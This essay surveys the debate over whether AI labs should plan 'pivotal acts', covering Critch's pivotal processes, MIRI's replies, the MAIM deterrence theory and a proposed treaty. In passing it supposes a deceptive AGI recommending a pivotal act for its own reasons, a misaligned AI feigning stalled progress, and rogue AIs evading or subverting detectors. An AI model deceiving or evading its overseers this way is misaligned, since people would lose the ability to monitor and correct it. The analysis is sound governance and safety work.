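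Moving the capability out of the labs removes the conflict of interest but only part of the fear. An emergency force that could act against an irresponsible nation would frighten any nation that expected to be called irresponsible. ARCHES had anticipated that countries would fight over who runs such an organization. Idea A therefore depends on a decision procedure that rivals accept, which Critch does not describe in the 2022 post.

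### Whether institutions would listen

A commenter on the post replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. According to the commenter, people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world much like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organizations do not. Telling them that the United Nations should do the job doesn't help if they cannot persuade it to. On this view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions, but they commit no fallacy. The commenter agreed with Critch about the drawbacks of advocating aggressive unilateral action.

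The objection identifies the premise missing from the three-step argument but does not establish that premise. Showing that regulation will probably fail is not enough, because a pivotal act will probably fail too. Another commenter guessed that many advocates would concede this but rate regulation's odds even lower. The choice depends on which route is more likely to succeed and what happens if each fails. A failed campaign for regulation would lose time but leave the danger roughly unchanged, while a failed attempt to disable every other AI project could start a war or release a misaligned AI.

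Critch only outlines his own proposal. He does not say which outsiders a lab should approach or how their rules would bind foreign competitors. One commenter made it more concrete by describing a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. The commenter added that a shock like Covid can change officials' priorities without making them wiser. Someone who had already met the regulators and prepared emergency trials before the pandemic would have won approval for a vaccine much faster. Similarly, a lab could prepare legislation and contacts before it has anything alarming to demonstrate. Critch welcomed this framing.

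Critch's argument is still weakest on speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison supports those who doubt that institutions can act quickly enough, although the White House has since backed outside evaluators at AI companies.

### Advice from an aligned AGI

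A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued that a lab's attitude before it has AGI hardly matters if the AGI it builds is aligned. An AGI that acts independently on good values will choose whichever is best, performing a pivotal act alone or working through many institutions. If the AGI is instead a tool that accepts correction, the lab will ask it what to do and let it change the lab's mind, whether that means dropping a bad plan for unilateral action or accepting a good one the lab would have opposed. The commenter concluded that the lab's initial attitude should not affect the race either, since rivals can foresee all this.

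This reply assumes that the lab already has the aligned AGI, but most of the harms Critch describes come earlier, during the years of development, when the lab hires its staff, alienates its neighbours and alarms its competitors. If that alarm makes everyone hurry, the first AGI is less likely to be aligned and able to give good advice. Rivals also cannot count on the AGI's advice, because they cannot tell from outside whether it will be aligned, or to whose values. The lab may not be able to tell either. A deceptive system could recommend a pivotal act for its own reasons, and a team that had spent years planning one would have trouble noticing the deception.

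Another participant pointed out that a successful process might prevent anyone from building autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment. The commenter accepted that the argument would not apply in that case. The dispute would then be about whether such a process is feasible, and the commenter thought a Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem was much more likely to succeed.

### Stigma and a break-even case

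Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected less to Critch's alternative than to the stigma he saw Critch attaching to pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should try to reduce that stigma while also promoting other routes to safety. In his view, if people learn to see every pivotal act as villainy, humanity gives up in advance on the scenarios where only such an act could save it. Bensinger himself thinks most of humanity's hope lies in someone carrying out a pivotal act.

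An illustrative calculation shows what the 10% figure implies for a lab deciding whether to plan a pivotal act. Suppose planning raises the chance of survival by *g* in worlds where a pivotal act is necessary and lowers it by *h* in all other worlds. The overall change is 0.1*g* − 0.9*h*, so planning raises the overall chance of survival only if *h* is less than *g*/9. For example, if planning adds 18 percentage points where an act is necessary, it must lower the chance by less than 2 points elsewhere.

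In general, planning is worthwhile only if *h* is less than *g* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an act is necessary. This limit is *g*/49 if *p* is 2% and 4*g* if *p* is 80%, so people who disagree about *p* can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about all the harms Critch lists. Those harms also occur when an act is necessary, so *g* is the benefit of being prepared minus the harms in that case. If the extra racing outweighs that benefit, *g* is negative and planning is never worthwhile, but nobody has measured *g* or *h*.

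Critch's calculation applies to labs that plan a pivotal act, while Bensinger was mainly defending people who discuss the idea. Most of the harms Critch describes come from recruiting a team to perform the act, and researchers outside the labs can study when one might be necessary without doing that. A reader can therefore accept his case against Idea B and still want open discussion.

Another participant in the thread guessed that an act planned as a pivotal act had only a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and thought that the stigma on LessWrong was instead against gentler proposals. Bensinger offered to publicly encourage people to take distributed processes seriously, while giving those processes a 2–5% chance of being how the future is saved, if Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

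### Fear and racing between states

The closest later treatment of Critch's claims about fear is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which applies to governments. In it, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have a reason to act whatever they expect from the project, because everyone is in danger if the leading state loses control of its AI, and the other states are at its mercy if it keeps control.

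Hendrycks and his co-authors apply this to a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would respond before the project finished. As precedents, they cite Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that fear of a rival's breakthrough can lead people to consider attacking first. But neither attack took place, and both the Soviet Union and China developed nuclear weapons.

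Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Critch that the prospect of total victory makes people accept more danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They argue that officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

They disagree with Critch, who expects frightened rivals to hurry and cut corners. They expect the threat of sabotage to hold everyone back, producing a stalemate that delays superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for both a peaceful version, in which the threat alone leads countries to restrain themselves, and a violent one, in which they escalate from cyberattacks to destroying data centres. Much depends on whether rivals can see a project and disrupt it in time. If so, fear can deter,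 but rivals who suspect a hidden project that they cannot reach have more reason to race.

The theory also weakens the case for Critch's remedy. Under MAIM, rivals respond to what a project could do, so a lab that sincerely renounced pivotal acts would still alarm them if it neared a decisive lead. Renouncing the intention might reduce their fear, but only if they could verify it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections and shared off-switches to stabilize the standoff, and the off-switches resemble Critch's Idea A. These arguments rely on an analogy with nuclear strategy, and states have armies and spies that companies lack, so they support his claims about labs only indirectly.

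A milder real case came in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development and, in the same essay, for tighter limits on China's access to chips. He wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". China's commerce ministry criticized the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called its rhetoric "hostile" in the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Amodei's plan to stay ahead provoked resentment even though he had proposed no force. But the Global Times is a state newspaper, and China has its own reasons to oppose export controls. Critch's argument also predicts that Chinese labs would speed up or take less care, and the criticism is not evidence that they did.

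### What AI companies say about a decisive lead

Critch remarked in 2022 that successful labs, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Taken literally, the remark is still true of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the company's "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices that competitors then copy to attract staff and customers, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company preparing to overpower its rivals would have little reason to slow itself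 down or invite outside evaluators.

Anthropic does want democracies to have a decisive lead, though. In a paper on AI competition in 2028, it describes a scenario in which they hold a "commanding lead" over China, and urges policymakers to bring it about through tighter chip controls and faster adoption of AI. Amodei likewise writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. These are lawful government policies, so they fall outside Critch's definition of force. But they share a premise with the case for a pivotal act, that it matters greatly who is ahead at the critical time, and Critch blamed this kind of contest for racing.

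OpenAI's position is harder to judge. In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic saw no need to slow its own training, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum" (Tech Brew, 2026). Altman was describing OpenAI's priorities and did not say what the company would do if it alone had AGI. Public statements are also limited evidence, because a lab that planned to disable its competitors would have good reason to hide it.

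## Pivotal processes and the replies from MIRI

Critch thinks humanity needs the change that a pivotal act is meant to bring about. In June 2022, the month *AGI Ruin* appeared, he published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which separates the change from the way it happens. A pivotal outcome is the safer state of the world, and a pivotal process is a way of reaching it in which several states, companies or other institutions each carry out part of the change.

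### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear emitters would be ready to fire electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics, at any machines that appear to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed and built the emitters and each country installed them on its own territory. Critch admits that the system needs many more details before it could make the world safe, but asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would.

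Critch calls a multipolar pivotal process safer than a pivotal act because it can happen piece by piece and does not change the whole world at once. He also calls it easier, because the participants would not keep alarming others with a plan to transform the world alone, and no lab would need staff willing to break into other companies. He concedes that reaching an outcome through many actors is usually harder, but thinks this case is an exception. He does not predict that humanity will succeed.

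Building the immune system piecemeal is safer only if the danger arrives slowly. If one country installs emitters first and they fire at a hospital's computers, other countries can correct the design before they copy it. But Critch does not discuss the drawback that, until the system is finished, a rogue AI can run undisturbed in the places it doesn't cover.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing political leaders with drones to spare civilians. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about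 how scary such things are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

Another participant restated the dispute in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss in polite company. On this reading, Critch believes that some route to a pivotal outcome stays inside the window, while Yudkowsky argues that the immune system falls outside it. The participant also raised the stronger possibility that every practical route includes something outside the window.

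Yudkowsky's questions are mostly about the outcome, which Critch had asked readers to take for granted. They still matter for comparing the two routes. A process needs no dictatorship in countries that agree to take part, but if a country refuses, the others have to either leave it out or force it to comply. How violent the process becomes therefore depends on how many countries refuse and whether they could build dangerous AI on their own.

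When Critch first proposed that humanity develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, Yudkowsky called it obviously impossible in real life. As a test of what institutions can do, he told Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He said that should be vastly simpler. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote new rules. The order does more than Yudkowsky's remark would suggest, but it restricts only one government's funding and is far from a worldwide ban.

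### False alarms and misses

Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who had built hardware and software systems for a living, answered that Rowhammer works only under narrow conditions. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software and run code on the target without interruption for minutes to days. The commenter added that engineers don't need superhuman AI to build a machine that is effectively impossible to hack. They can store fixed software in read-only memory, accept no outside code, and have three computers vote on each result.

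A detector of rogue AI can't close itself off in this way, because it has to read whatever traffic the AI sends. Anonymousaisafety sketched a defence in which many machines inspect the traffic and can send only one kind of encrypted alert to a central supervisor. Each machine also regularly signals that it is still working, and people review every alert before anything fires. An attacker might still take over one inspecting machine and forge an alert. More importantly, the detector can fail without an attack if it doesn't recognize a rogue AI.

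Another participant described four possibilities for such a detector:

- If it is imprecise and fires readily, it shuts down nearly every computer.
- If it is imprecise and fires reluctantly, a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- If it is precise but its makers never update it, they must have solved a very hard problem once and for all, without testing it on the newest AI.
- If it is precise because its makers keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people and machines that write the updates.

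Anonymousaisafety suspected that non-nuclear pulse weapons still need explosive warheads, so an emitter would amount to a missile with a smaller explosion. If the suspect machine were in Russia or China, a false alarm could mean firing a missile into a nuclear-armed state.

The system would need an extremely low error rate to avoid striking harmless machines. Suppose it checks 100 million machines once a day and wrongly flags one check in a billion. It would make 36.5 billion checks a year and order about 36 strikes on harmless machines. Its operators could demand stronger evidence before firing, but then they would miss more rogue AIs, and missing even one might end the world.

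A pivotal process changes who bears these errors. If each country controls the emitters on its own soil, no missile has to cross a border, so false alarms are less dangerous. But misses are more likely, because a government might hesitate to destroy its own most valuable AI project.

### Bensinger's objections to a search limited to processes

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said that humanity should choose one if it turns out to be the option most likely to succeed. He thought "burn all GPUs" was a needlessly dangerous example. He preferred a variant of Yudkowsky's example of copying researchers into computers, in which thousands of copies would monitor the world's AI projects and intervene in dangerous ones without destroying property on a mass scale.

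He opposed looking only for processes, for four reasons:

- He guessed that something local, sudden and act-like would be necessary, even if it was milder than burning GPUs.
- The problem is already so hard that he did not want to rule out any options in advance.
- He feared that people would propose elaborate schemes with many steps and actors, in which it is harder to see the part that saves the world and to spot its flaws.
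- He expected committees and delays to ruin some projects that would otherwise have worked.

Bensinger also separated two meanings of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause harm itself, or less likely to be followed by harm. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic. Blocking them reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a lab that renounces pivotal acts may reduce its own chance of destroying the world without reducing the overall chance that the world is destroyed.

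The distinction is a good answer to the claim that piecemeal change is safer, since that claim is mainly about the harm a change might do. It is a weaker answer to Critch's argument about fear, because a lab that frightens its rivals into hurrying makes the world more dangerous in both senses.

Bensinger favours friendly measures that slow the whole field before anyone can build AGI. Once a group knows how to build it, he expects some AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process comes first, and he expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. He compares adding unnecessary steps to the careful project at that stage to suicide, since the project may finish too late or skip safety work to save time. This argument applies to a process that only careful groups join. One that bound every developer would also slow the careless ones, and might give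 the careful group more time.

Writers at MIRI have a separate answer to the complaint that a pivotal act lets a few people decide everyone's future. They agree that a small group should not do that, and would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration if one existed. Since none does, they want whoever has the first aligned AGI to end the immediate danger with a pivotal act, then hand the larger decisions to some process that lets moral views keep developing. But the rest of the world would have to trust that group to give up its power, and Critch's argument about fear applies to the years before anyone can see whether it will.

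### The dispute over continuity

Another critic in the discussion argued that looking for a pivotal act makes people overlook gradual improvements. A measure with an 80% chance of persuading a further 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously would not count as a pivotal act, and neither would a set of small changes that together shifted the whole industry. The critic traced the disagreement to people's prior expectations about whether change is usually smooth or abrupt.

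Bensinger said his view rests on two premises about AGI in particular, not on any general belief in sharp turns. The first is that AGI is an invention, so at some point it goes from not working to working. The second is that general intelligence is powerful in many fields at once. He argued that the methods that make someone a good physicist overlap so much with those of chemistry and biology that it would be odd to build an AI that excelled at physics but could learn neither of the others. He also pointed out that humans never evolved a separate part of the brain for any science. If AGI is therefore a sudden and enormous danger, he concluded, people will have to act fast or die.

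The critic replied that Bensinger's expectations fit together suspiciously well. Bensinger expects a jump when researchers discover a new kind of system, jumps in the abilities of individual systems, and a sudden rescue. The critic took this as a sign that one intuition produces all three expectations and guides the search for arguments. Bensinger answered that the third expectation follows from the first two, because the response to a sudden danger would need to be sudden too.

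Bensinger's explanation accounts for the pattern just as well, and an intuition can be correct wherever it came from. But although a sudden danger calls for a fast response, that response doesn't have to come from one actor. Several governments could agree on a shutdown procedure years in advance and carry it out in a day. Bensinger's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that they won't prepare one, which is a claim about politics and doesn't follow from anything about AGI.

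Critch also thought that people who see doom as nearly certain have more reason to gamble on drastic acts. Bensinger rejected this description too. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, which people should use only if it fits.

*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay from the same month, explains what gradual change would make possible. On the discontinuous view, AI systems are either too weak to help with alignment or strong enough to kill everyone, and actions are either weak or pivotal. On the continuous view, there are systems in between, and some will try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers could keep testing for deception during training and stop when it increased. They could also try out alignment methods on these systems and show others convincing evidence of danger.

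A commenter on the essay imagined an AI that improves continuously from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would be too fast for anyone to make much use of the change. The essay's author replied that developers could halt the training at roughly human level if they had fast enough oversight. Another commenter worried that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The first commenter expected the change to take a year or two, but thought people would waste that time because the safety problems would be hard and competition would prevent a pause.

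A pivotal process depends less on whether AI capabilities rise smoothly than on whether institutions respond faster than they rise. By 2026 some of the predicted in-between systems existed. The swarm of AI agents that attacked unrelated computers, which Amodei described in his call for slower development, was dangerous enough to serve as a warning but too weak to destroy the world. That favours the essay's view of the period so far. It does not rule out a later jump, and a warning helps only if governments act on it in time.

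### Whether defence could be enough

*Continuity Assumptions* suggested keeping the world on a path where no single AI can kill everyone, as is true today. No one would then need to trust one overwhelmingly powerful system. A commenter answered that people and their AIs would have to build defences against engineered plagues, hostile nanotechnology, attacks on power grids, tricks that start a nuclear war, and many other threats, all before an out-of-control AI could use them. The defenders would also obey laws and distrust their own AIs. Military officers, for example, would probably refuse to give an AI full access to nuclear computer systems, even to protect them.

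The commenter allowed that humanity might survive the failure of one defence, though not the one against nanotechnology. If ten independent defences each have a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is about 35%, but the chance that at least nine are ready is about 74%. These figures are illustrative, and real failures would probably not be independent, since the same slow politics could delay all ten.

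In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steve Byrnes similarly doubts that good AGIs could hold off bad ones. He thinks attackers may have the advantage, and that people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them defend the world. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct, or building a massive defence system.

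If Byrnes is right, the mild versions of a pivotal process fail. But his conclusion does not require a single actor, because a coalition of states could forcibly prevent AGI or build the defence system. He is pessimistic about coordination, so he would probably consider such a coalition unlikely too.

### MIRI's treaty as a pivotal process

One participant in the 2022 discussion thought the main question was whether a process could plausibly reach any pivotal outcome. A world where nobody else has the hardware to build AGI is clearly safe from other people's AGI, and a pivotal act could in principle produce it. The participant knew of no equally concrete proposal for a process, and thought the abstract advantages of a process meant little without one.

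MIRI has since made a concrete proposal of its own. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The treaty meets Critch's definition of a pivotal process because many states would each carry out part of the change. Governments would negotiate it openly, so it should also cause less alarm than a lab's plan to disable its rivals.

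It is less piecemeal than Critch's ideal, because the main limits would have to bind the United States and China at about the same time. Neither could safely stop for long while the other continued. Yudkowsky's own questions also apply to it, since someone has to monitor the computers and someone has to deal with countries that refuse. He wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Action by many states, which he and Critch can both support, may therefore still involve force.

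Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Bensinger raised a version of the second problem in 2022, when he asked how any alternative to a pivotal act would work once a personal computer could train an AGI able to destroy the world. Tracking large collections of chips would then no longer be enough. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent the discovery of methods that would make such training possible, but research is harder for governments to monitor than chips.

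The laws that Amodei proposed in 2026 fit Critch's definition less fully. They would be a process, since they would divide the work among companies, inspectors and legislators and could take effect one at a time. But the outcome would not yet be pivotal, because American laws would not bind Chinese labs. The laws would slow some developers without stopping others from building a dangerous system.

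### Critch's later work

Critch has continued to favour cooperation between institutions. His priorities for the field in May 2023 included more empathy, bringing together people with different concerns about AI, and less vilification of OpenAI. These priorities fit his 2022 argument, since a process that depends on companies' cooperation is unlikely to succeed if safety advocates treat them as enemies.

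In October 2024 Critch explained that he had started to work on AI for healthcare because he feared "industrial dehumanization", an outcome close to the one in his Production Web stories. He chose healthcare because it looks after human bodies, so a strong AI healthcare industry might keep part of the economy serving human welfare. Such an industry would be one contribution to a pivotal process, but it would give nobody the power to shut down a dangerous AI, so it would have to work alongside something like a treaty.
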